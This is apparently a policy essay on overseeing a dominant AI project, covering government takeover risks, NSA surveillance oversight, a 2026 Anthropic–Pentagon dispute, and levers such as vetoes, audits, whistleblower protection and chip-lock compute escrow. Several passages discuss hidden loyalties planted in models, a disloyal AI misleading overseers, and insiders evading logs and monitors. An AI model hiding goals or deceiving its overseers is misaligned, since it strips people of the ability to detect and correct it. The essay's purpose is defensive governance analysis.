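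A dominant AI project might have plenty of cash and leaders whom its staff admired. A regulator that wanted the option of a takeover would have to find replacement managers in advance and make sure that they, not the dismissed executives, would control the models and computing accounts. It would also have to act earlier than a mortgage regulator, because public money could cover losses on mortgages but couldn't bring back a stolen model.

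Ending the takeover has been harder than starting it. The agency was meant to return the companies to health or wind them up, but it still controlled both in 2025. It had also become less independent, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the president could dismiss its director at will. In March 2025 a new director, Bill Pulte, made himself chair of both companies' boards, so he led the companies he regulated.

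## Who checks the government when it oversees or owns the project?

In 2025 the official who regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac became chair of both companies. A government strong enough to restrain a dominant AI project might also decide to run it, and would have far more to gain than from running two mortgage companies. The project's models could help officials watch their critics, win wars and stay in office.

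Few people outside the executive branch could stop officials who misused the project. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that government contracts often forbid AI companies from keeping any record of how officials use their models, and that legislators often lack both access and expertise. Making the models obey more reliably wouldn't help, because they would also obey an official who was staging a coup.

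### How well has America overseen the NSA?

The closest precedent is the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. It has no domestic rival, its work is secret, and it can use the same equipment to spy on Americans.

Until the 1970s, almost nobody outside the executive branch checked the NSA. In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church found that three telegraph companies had been giving the agency and its predecessors copies of international telegrams since 1945. The NSA had also kept a watch list of Americans that included civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. An internal history that the agency declassified in 2013 revealed that Church had been on the list.

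Congress responded by setting up permanent intelligence committees. In 1978 it also created a special court that must approve intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. The Chief Justice picks its judges from the ordinary federal courts, so the president can't choose or dismiss them. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side.

Between 1979 and 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved almost 34,000 applications and rejected 11, which led critics to call it a rubber stamp. Those figures leave out applications that government lawyers rewrote or withdrew after the judges objected. Later statistics include them. In 2017 the court granted 1,147 of 1,614 applications (71%) as submitted, modified 391, rejected 50 in part and rejected 26 outright.

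The judges' bigger problem was that they didn't know the facts. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. The court had approved this in 2006, on condition that the NSA search the records only for numbers it had reason to link to terrorism. After the leak, the government declassified rulings showing that the NSA had been automatically checking new records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the court's standard. The judges learned this only when government lawyers told them in January 2009, more than two and a half years after they first approved the programme.

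In 2011 the judges learned that another programme had been collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. Judge John Bates noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted to substantially misrepresenting a major programme. The court imposed restrictions, but it had no investigators. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, said in 2013 that it had to rely on the government to report its own violations.

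Some members of Congress knew more but could do little with the information. When the Bush administration began wiretapping without the court's approval in 2001, it briefed only a few senior legislators. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in 2003 that he couldn't evaluate the programme, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and wasn't allowed to consult his staff. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence at a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director denied that it did so knowingly. Wyden knew otherwise but couldn't say so without revealing classified information.

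In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the phone programme, and Congress ended it. Congress also gave the surveillance court a panel of outside experts who could challenge the government's arguments in novel cases, and required officials to publish significant rulings.

Compliance problems continued, this time mostly at the FBI. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The inspector general then sampled 29 other applications. The FBI couldn't find the supporting files for four of them, and all of the other 25 contained apparent errors or poorly supported claims.

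A surveillance court ruling published in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of intercepted messages over several years, including searches for protesters and political donors. By then the FBI had changed its software so that agents no longer searched those messages by default. Its searches for Americans fell from about three million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. One large hacking investigation had inflated the 2021 figure, but the software change probably did more to reduce searches than years of warnings from the judges.

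Some of these checks also depend on the president's restraint. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law requires. He also removed three of the four members of the board that reviews how surveillance affects privacy, which left the board without a quorum.

A court or committee overseeing a government AI project would need to see the project's records for itself. Forethought proposes that the law require officials to log all government use of AI, and that software automatically report suspicious uses to a court or a congressional committee. Oversight could work better this way than it did at the NSA, because AI systems create written records as they work. But the overseers would have to receive the logs directly, before officials could edit them, and read them quickly, since several generations of AI models can appear in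 the time it took the surveillance court to learn about the NSA's list.

### Why did the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic?

A company's contract may also limit what officials do with AI. In 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set out to remove that limit.

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the defence department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the United States District Court, Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted that the department not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without human control. Anthropic argued that surveillance law didn't account for what AI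 could do, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons by itself.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit. Once it delivered a model, it couldn't see the department's requests, alter the model or switch it off.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. He threatens to label it a supply chain risk, or to compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. |
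| 26 February | Anthropic refuses. |
| 27 February | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company. |
| 3–4 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk. The official who wrote the justification emails Amodei that the two sides are "very close" to a deal. |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington. |
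| Late March | Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocks the measures before her. |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a parallel designation. |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims. |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the parallel designation by two votes to one. |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks that court to rehear the case. |

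Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two laws, both of which let the department exclude suppliers who might compromise its systems. In the law at issue in Lin's court, Congress defined the danger as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary".

Judge Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a chance to respond before acting. The government justified its three actions with only a four-page memo, written after it had already taken two of them. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, then called it a threat a few days later.

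The judges in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She didn't think Congress had meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

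The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

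### A dangerous use, or a private veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. AFPI, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, accepts that national security shouldn't put the government beyond judicial review, but argues that a company can't embed itself in military systems while reserving "a private veto over lawful operations". Unlike a president, Anthropic's chief executive can't be voted out. Even if Anthropic's two limits were wise, another company could use the same power to impose its own politics on the military.

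The government also worried that it would have to trust Anthropic to build future versions of Claude. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that the AI available in three months would be totally different from today's. Even if the department had thoroughly tested one version of Claude, it would soon need another. An official also complained that Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission whenever it needed an exception.

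Anthropic could reply that legality is a weak safeguard when officials interpret the law in secret. The surveillance court kept approving the NSA's phone programme for nine years before an appeals court found that no law had authorised it. A company that had agreed to allow all lawful uses would have had little contractual basis for refusing to help.

Separating buying from punishing resolves much of the disagreement. A democratic government shouldn't have to buy a product on terms it dislikes, and Lin left the department free to choose another supplier. But Hegseth also tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. If officials can punish a refusal this way, few companies will turn down their requests.

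The refusal had little effect on what the military could do, because Hegseth could turn to other suppliers that hadn't asked for the same limits. A dominant project would have no comparable competitor, so its refusal would be much more effective, and the government would be much more tempted to compel it or take it over.

### Who should be able to block a model?

The Anthropic case is a reason to be careful about giving officials more power over AI companies. But the government couldn't restrain a dominant project without some power to stop a dangerous training run or release. Recent American proposals differ in how they divide that power.

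| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | What appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | The government | Presumably the risk assessments and outside tests that the plan would require | Normally a lawsuit after the decision |
| Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October 2026 | A court, at the government's request | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | A higher court |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 | Congress bans release in advance unless the developer joins a testing programme run by the Energy Department | Whether the developer has taken part and supplied what officials asked for | Normally a lawsuit after the decision |

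Amodei's plan would let the government block risky training as well as releases. It would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules written by a leading company would protect that company.

Safety advocates criticised Anthropic's leaked draft as weaker than legislation already before Congress. The draft would require the government to prove that a catastrophe was both likely and imminent. That would be very hard, since even Anthropic, which has more access than the government, has had trouble telling whether its models have crossed a danger threshold. The draft would also override some state laws, which could weaken overseers such as California's attorney general. Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

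The Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, avoids the problem of proof. A developer that released an advanced model without taking part in the Energy Department's tests would owe at least $1 million a day. But the bill requires developers only to take part in the tests, not to pass them, so the department could discover a serious danger and still lack clear power to stop the release.

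A good reason to involve a court is that a judge whom the president can't dismiss is less likely to block a model because its developer criticised the president. The main drawback is delay. The appeals court in Washington took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case, even after expediting it, and a developer could finish a dangerous training run in much less time. A temporary order can be faster, and Judge Lin's took less than a month.

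In a surveillance emergency, Congress lets the attorney general approve a wiretap immediately but requires an application to the surveillance court within seven days. An AI law could likewise let officials halt a training run at once and require them to justify the halt to a judge within a week. The developer would know about the order and could contest it, so the judge would hear a stronger opposing case than the surveillance court usually does. The judge would need independent technical advisers, or the ruling would depend on which side's experts sounded more convincing.

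All three proposals assume that the developer and the government are separate. If the executive branch ran the project, its officials would have to block their own work or take themselves to court.

### Bostrom's case for a company with many owners

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would keep the government and the developer separate. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under ordinary corporate law, with shares that people and governments around the world can buy. The host government could still regulate the company, block an unsafe product or stop the development of more advanced models. But it would promise not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively. Bostrom calls the result "a kind of dual veto", because the company and the government would each hold significant power.

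To make the promise believable, the company could put some of its data centres abroad. Foreign governments could also share the keys to its American data centres, so that shutting them down would require two-thirds of the key-holders to agree and no single country could do it alone. Wide ownership would help too, since influential people in many countries would lose money if the host country seized the company.

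Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is roughly 0.90 to 0.92. It would be 0.96 for a state project in which all Americans had an equal stake and nobody else had any.

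That calculation is more informative about money than about control. Members of the public can now buy shares in Anthropic, for example, but the founders can outvote them all with a single Class F share. Bostrom's own example includes founder shares with 1,000 votes each. Even if every share carried equal votes, a few large investment funds would cast many of them, though Bostrom compares this to citizens delegating power to elected representatives.

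The dispute with the Pentagon offers some support for the dual veto. Anthropic was able to sue the government, which a state laboratory couldn't have done. Former judges, retired military officers, technology trade groups and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting the company. But the two courts disagreed, so it is unclear how much ordinary law would protect a company whose technology the government considered vital.

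Speed is a harder problem for the proposal. Bostrom accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI advanced very quickly, and suggests putting officials inside the company, creating a joint oversight board or even forming a partnership. But the more closely the company and the government worked together, the less we could expect either to restrain the other. If the company's leaders were the danger, the protections against seizure, such as its foreign data centres, could also help them escape a justified takeover.

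### The case for a public project

Supporters of public ownership can answer that shareholders want a return, while voters also care about safety and freedom. The US Constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches apply to the government but mostly not to private companies. Congress could also cut a public project's funding, which it can't do to a profitable company.

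These advantages depend on legislators and voters knowing what the project is doing. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman learned of it only when he became president. A public AI project might be just as secret. Forethought expects a government to create one in response to a crisis, using whatever plans are available, and wants someone to prepare a plan in advance, with outside audits and an expiry date.

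A public project would be easier to justify if Congress and the courts could scrutinize it, and a private one would be easier to justify if its owners could overrule its managers in practice. Both conditions would be hard to maintain once the project became powerful.

### Could several states share control?

Another way to check a government is to give other governments a share of the project. Bostrom discusses Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to build a satellite communications network. Member countries invested in it and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. A separate assembly gave each country one vote, and some decisions needed a supermajority. The United States began with 61% of the shares, and an American company, Comsat, managed the system. Later rules stopped any member from casting more than 40% of the board's votes.

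Suppose four democracies own an AI project, with 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of the votes, and every large training run needs a two-thirds majority. The largest member could block a run by itself, but could approve one only with the support of two others. Any two of the smaller members could also block a run.

The members would do better to require a two-thirds vote to start or continue a training run than to require one to stop it. If stopping a run took two-thirds, the largest member could protect a dangerous run by itself. But requiring two-thirds to proceed would also let members block useful work to extract concessions from each other, as the holders of compute keys could.

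Members' votes would mean little if the host country could seize the data centres. Members could spread the chips across several countries or share the keys to them, but each extra site would give spies another target. A project with staff from many countries would also be harder to keep secure.

Intelsat's members started quickly under interim rules, but the permanent ones didn't take effect until 1973. An AI project could become dominant in much less time, so its interim rules would have to include the most important checks. Joint control also might not prevent a race. The Soviet Union and its allies built a rival network called Intersputnik, and China could likewise continue its own AI projects if it were left out or didn't trust the other members.

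## Which levers cover each other's failures, and which fail together?

Even a project that several states owned would need auditors, staff who could speak up and someone able to stop its chips. The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that each lever works alone, at a single dominant project, in roughly the form it takes or would take today.

| Test | Veto | Outside audit | Whistleblower protection | Compute escrow | Charter commitment |
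|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns in time | Weak: managers supply most of the facts | Fair: auditors read internal records, but only where they have access | Fair: staff see trouble first, until AI replaces them | Weak: chips count operations, not dangers | Weak: a promise detects nothing |
| Independent | Fair: members may also sit on the company's board | Fair: it depends on who appoints and pays the auditor | Weak: staff rely on the project's pay and shares | Fair: outside key-holders can be independent, but cloud companies profit from the project | Weak: the company usually writes and interprets the text |
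| Can stop or punish | Strong: it can legally block a decision | Weak: auditors can only report | Weak: staff can only warn or resign | Strong: key-holders can stop the chips | Fair: a court can act if someone has standing |
| Will use its power | Fair: short delays are easy, but long ones are expensive | Fair: honesty is risky if the client can drop the auditor | Weak: speaking up can end a career | Fair: a shutdown hurts everyone who relies on the project | Weak: keeping the promise may cost billions |
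| Project obeys | Weak: staff may side with managers | Weak: managers can ignore a report | Weak: often nobody has a duty to act on a warning | Strong: locked chips need no cooperation, unless someone tampers with them | Fair: courts can enforce a promise, but slowly |
| Hard to remove | Fair: a state may have to consent | Weak: most access rests on contracts | Fair: the law protects staff, but the project can automate their jobs | Fair: locks stay in the chips, but the project may design its own | Weak: managers can rewrite a policy, though not a certificate |

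Of these levers, only vetoes and escrow can stop a project, but the people who hold them depend on auditors and staff to find out what it is doing. A committee with a veto needs auditors or staff to tell it what managers leave out. Escrow key-holders need someone to judge that a model is dangerous before they refuse a licence. Staff need to reach someone with power, and they are more likely to risk speaking up if they expect that person to act.

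A charter needs someone with evidence to enforce it, but it also helps the other levers. It gives auditors a standard to check the project against, and it lets a committee refuse a release because the project broke a rule, without proving that disaster is likely.

When everything works, an engineer warns an evaluator, who checks the records and tells the committee. The committee refuses permission, and if managers carry on anyway, the key-holders let the chips' licence expire. That last step doesn't depend on the staff's loyalty, so it provides a means of enforcement that OpenAI's board lacked in 2023.

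No lever rates as strong on overseers' willingness to use it, and adding levers doesn't fix that. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Credit Suisse. The Swiss regulator had broad powers and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. One remedy is to have a project stop by default unless overseers act to let it continue. Another is to set the trigger in advance, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading after a sharp fall.

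### What can disable several levers at once?

Control of information is the most dangerous shared weakness. If managers classify a model as secret, evaluators may lose access to it, staff can't describe it, and the committee doesn't know there is anything to veto. Key-holders then renew licences based on incomplete reports. The overseers may also rely on the project's own AI to search its records, so one disloyal system could mislead all of them.

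Appointments can also make levers fail together. A chief executive who influences the choice of directors, evaluators and key-holders has some power over three levers, and so does a president who appoints the regulator, the inspector general and the key-holders.

Levers can also fail together because those who operate them depend on the project for money. A project may supply the committee's staff, pay for the evaluators' computing and be the biggest customer of the cloud company that is supposed to cut it off. Employees who own shares may be less willing to raise warnings or to obey an order that would cost the project a lot of money.

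Rosenbacke and colleagues point to a stricter standard at NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that could endanger astronauts.

Suppose managers, auditors and staff each have an independent 50% chance of telling a committee about a danger. The committee then has an 88% chance of hearing about it from at least one of them. If the project's leaders also have a 30% chance of being able to silence all three at once, the committee's chance of hearing falls to 61%. Adding a fourth source that is just as likely to report, and that the leaders could silence along with the others, would raise it to only 66%. Halving the leaders' chance of silencing everyone would raise it to 74%, so protecting the existing levers from a common failure can help more than adding another.

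### A package for preventing accidents

Hastings-Woodhouse designed seven safety features for a project run by the US government. They are rapid reporting of dangers, rules for pausing, a board with binding powers, audit and risk monitoring, a division that studies foreign rivals, research on verifying treaties, and a plan for using AI in research.

The pause rules combine several of these features. Any worried technician could halt a training run through a designated contact, who would be kept away from the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. The technician might then have an hour to justify the halt to the internal auditors and risk monitors. A credible concern would reach the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume.

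The board would also vote before training began, before anyone used the model internally and before the model received new permissions. Each step would need a supermajority and evidence from the developers that it was safe. Because a divided board would stop the project, this requirement deals with the willingness problem better than a power to intervene does.

She suggests modeling the board's membership on that of the agency that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints the agency's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can come from one party. She also wants to keep the people who estimate the risk separate from those who manage it.

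The package does well at giving the board information and authority, but less well at making the project obey. Every pause goes through one contact, whom the leaders might replace. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes chip locks for verifying international agreements. If the board held keys to similar locks on the project's own chips, it could enforce its votes. She mostly leaves concentration of power out of her scope, but she wants a plan in case insiders attempt a coup.

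### A package for preventing coups

Forethought starts from the danger that Hastings-Woodhouse sets aside. It wants AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help insert secret loyalties. Different teams would handle different stages of training, so that no single team could easily corrupt a model. The project would also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places to reveal any later tampering.

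Auditors would see the training data and code as well as the model. Forethought cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which several teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. The teams with access to the model's training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

For a single project, Forethought adds oversight by legislators, courts and ideally allied countries. The legislature might have to approve the appointment and removal of senior officials, and several private companies could sell access to the project's systems. These measures address the shared weaknesses because no single leader would control all the information and appointments.

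Forethought also argues that safeguards can work even if a determined leader could remove them, because many leaders would seize power only if they came across an easy opportunity. That is plausible but hard to test. A government could abuse the package by installing its allies as supervisors and calling this protection against a coup. The package does less to prevent honest mistakes, because a project can obey the law, serve nobody's private ambitions and still release a model it doesn't understand.

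### A project that only trains models

Tom Davidson has suggested limiting a single project to pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, and to assessing the resulting models for catastrophic risks. The project could do only the further training it needed for its own research and safety tests. More than five private companies would adapt the models and build and sell products.

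This would prevent a race between Western pre-training projects while keeping competition for customers. The project couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or use its AI for lobbying. The companies would also examine its models closely and could complain if one behaved strangely, which would give overseers information they wouldn't get from a fully merged project.

But every company would build on the same models, so a loyalty hidden during pre-training might spread to all their products. The companies could still race one another in the later stages of training, which can also add dangerous abilities. The project would also keep the AI agents that do AI research, which its leaders would most want for themselves. Secret breaches would be the hardest to spot, as with a ban like Bell's on entering other businesses. Davidson acknowledges that more work is needed to establish whether anyone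 could reliably limit the project's power.

### A rushed release

Suppose a project has promised its lenders a new model by the end of the quarter, and managers want to release it before testers have finished measuring its hacking abilities. The testers know the work is unfinished. Evaluators working inside the project can also see that the results are missing and tell the committee that can veto the release.

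If the project's published policy requires the test, the committee can refuse without first arguing about how dangerous the model is. Staff can report the breach, and California law protects them if they do. The committee only has to ask for a few more weeks, so managers have little reason to revolt. Key-holders could refuse to license the chips that would serve customers, but they probably won't need to.

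The levers would probably catch this case, because many people know about it and a short delay is enough. But they could all miss a danger that the required tests don't measure. Auditors would then confirm that the project had followed its policy, and the committee would approve the release in good faith.

### A secret model

Suppose the chief executive and two engineers use an unreleased model to plan a lobbying campaign and to look for ways to hide a loyalty in its successor. A veto over releases is useless here because nobody asks to release anything. The charter may forbid what they are doing, but nobody who could enforce it knows. The work might use 1,000 of the project's 400,000 chips, or 0.25%, so key-holders who look only at total computing use won't notice.

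That leaves auditors and staff. Auditors could catch the three if they could see who used each model and for what, but not if their contract covered only one training run. One of the engineers could tell the auditors where to look, if they could talk without the company finding out.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, with tests for scheming and control before that use begins. A committee with a veto over internal use could then make its decision at that point. It could approve the model for particular purposes, and use for any other purpose would show up in the logs.

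If the chief executive can edit those logs and AI has replaced the two engineers, all five levers will probably miss the case.

### An official who demands exclusive access

Suppose a senior official cites a foreign threat and demands that only their own team use the project's strongest model, with no monitoring. The demand could build on an existing arrangement. Forethought notes that a recent executive order gives parts of the US government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, though this is a head start rather than exclusive use.

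The project's leaders know about the demand from the beginning, so finding out isn't the problem. Their board could refuse, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how refusing might hurt the project, and a board that the government appointed might not refuse at all. Evaluators could lose access once the work became classified. Staff could warn Congress only if they had a protected way to discuss secrets. The charter might support a refusal, but it wouldn't bind the official.

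Key-holders could deny the project more computing power, unless the government held enough of the keys. They couldn't stop the official from running a copy of the model on unlocked government chips. Several people would probably see this happening but be unable to stop it.

A better defence is to ensure that no official can quietly request exclusive access. Forethought's report on coups proposes that trusted outsiders, including legislators from several parties, get the same access to strategic AI as the head of state, or at least see how officials use it. An official who demanded sole use would then have to break a rule in front of political opponents. Wider access would also let more people use a dangerous model, so for weapons research Forethought prefers oversight by several public bodies.

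People have sometimes provided this kind of check by refusing orders. Several South Korean commanders did so during a constitutional crisis in 2024, whereas an AI trained only to obey would not have refused.

### What has to come before dominance?

A project that is still competing needs investors, chips, electricity, permits and staff who could work elsewhere, so others can ask for safeguards in return. Stix and colleagues suggest, for example, that a government could offer energy and better security in exchange for information about internal models. Others have less bargaining power once the project is dominant, because it needs less from them and they depend on it more.

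The most urgent parts of each lever are therefore those that the project could later refuse.

| Lever | Needed before dominance | Can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Legal authority, including over internal use, and appointments that managers don't control | The exact danger thresholds |
| Outside audit | A legal right of access and secure funding | Detailed standards |
| Whistleblower protection | A protected route to someone who can act | The size of any rewards |
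| Compute escrow | Locks on new chips and independent key-holders | The terms of each licence |
| Charter commitment | Outside consent or a long wait before anyone can weaken it | Clearer wording |

Chip locks need the earliest start. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate of about 18 months of intensive work for a convincing prototype of one flexible design, before anyone could fit it to chips in large numbers. If a law then requires locks on all new chips, and a project doubles its number of chips every year, half of its chips will have locks after one year and three-quarters after two. But the project will still have as many unlocked chips as it did when the law took effect.

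*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which premature rules could entrench ineffective policies, while delay could leave people exposed to serious harm. The division in the table reduces this problem because legislators can settle who has access and who can say no while leaving technical thresholds open. But they could still give these powers to the wrong body.

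Voluntary agreements can start sooner. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the accord includes internal and external audits and scrutiny by boards, and the White House was considering making it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more critically summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. A company that pulled far ahead could stop complying with a voluntary agreement.

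Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with publication, which a company can do alone, then moving to contracts that give an outsider the power to stop it, and finally to law. They concede that a company can withdraw from such a contract when a halt would be expensive, which is when the contract matters most. If a project could become dominant within a few years, it would be risky to wait for each stage to succeed before starting the next.

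Legislation isn't close. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan in Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

### Do layered checks cost too much?

The most obvious drawback is delay. If a project finishes a new model every three months and one team needs four months to review each, the team falls one model behind every year. If AI cuts development to one month, the team falls nine behind every year. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for unresolved questions that carry over into the next model. They propose that developers publish how long they take to build each model and how long outsiders take to check it, and say in advance what must be complete before the next step.

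More reviewers working in parallel would help, and so would lighter checks on easily reversed decisions. But Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that her rules would delay AGI until researchers can show that it is safe. Among those harmed by the delay would be people who would have benefited from earlier medical discoveries. The delay is justified only if the danger is serious and the extra time helps researchers reduce it.

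Layers of oversight can also blur responsibility. A director may approve a release because an auditor looked at it, while the auditor assumes that the board will weigh the remaining risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to own every important decision, with a record of who objected and what happened to the objection. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea, but it would help even if people used simple paperwork instead. Holding one person responsible could make people too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients, and suggest judging how someone made a decision, not only how it turned out.

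The hardest objection is that checks could let a less careful rival take the lead. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This objection is stronger when the lead is small. If checks slow a project by 20% while a rival advances at the project's old pace, an 18-month lead would last seven and a half years, but a three-month lead would last only 15 months. A rival whose own AI speeds up its research could catch up sooner.

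A truly dominant project can therefore accept more checks than one in a close race. But its leaders have a reason to exaggerate their rivals' progress. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later thought mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their own work less cautious. She would have a body separate from the developers track rivals.

This creates a timing problem, because the levers have to be in place while the race is still close and developers have the best excuse for refusing them. One answer is to apply the less burdensome checks, such as logging and access for auditors, to every leading developer now, and to write the more burdensome ones to take effect only when a developer is far ahead. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead already works this way, but Anthropic itself decides whether it has one. An outside body would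 have to make that decision, using evidence that the developer couldn't withhold.
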